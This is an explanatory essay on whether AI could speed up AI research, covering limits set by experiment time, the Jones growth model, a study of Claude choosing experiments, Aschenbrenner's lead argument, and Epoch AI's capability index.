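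If AI did its share of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast when AI did half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. A steady rise in AI's share from 50% to 90% would therefore speed research up fivefold, and the next nine percentage points would speed it up another tenfold. This is the best argument that gradual progress could end in something like a jump. But AI's work takes time, and experiments still occupy chips for days or weeks. If experiments account for a fifth of the time that research takes, the pace can never rise more than fivefold.

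Whether faster research would keep on accelerating depends on the two exponents in the Jones law of motion. If AI systems do all the research, so that the research input I rises in step with the technology A, the law becomes:

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. When λ is smaller, problems get harder faster than the AI researchers improve, and growth slows. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the economy-wide estimate, each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate by about three-quarters. If β for AI software were only 0.5, each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 40%. Nobody has a reliable figure for β in AI research, so this part of the dispute remains open.

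Some of the inputs are clearly improving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research problems and let it choose the experiments. It used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts on each problem, and this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing experiments is only one part of research, and a separate coding agent ran them, but many people expected the choosing to need human judgement for longer.

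If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner's argument for securing even a small lead depends on a speed-up of this kind. His critics can answer that the rival would speed up too and stay three months behind, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it. A small lead would therefore be decisive only if those two and a half years of progress included something that could disable a rival within three months.

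Opinions about how much AI will speed up science in general vary just as widely. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology and warn that it could slow science by making wrong theories more useful for prediction. AI systems have since proved several famous mathematical conjectures, so doubters can no longer argue that AI makes no original discoveries. Their doubts about laboratory science are harder to settle, because chemists still have to make and test each new material.

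Epoch AI's index offers a rough check on whether faster research is already speeding up AI progress. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and if that were enough to accelerate progress, the index should have started to rise faster. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described the trend as a straight line, at 14 points a year. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so an acceleration that began inside a laboratory this autumn would not show up until the laboratory released the models.
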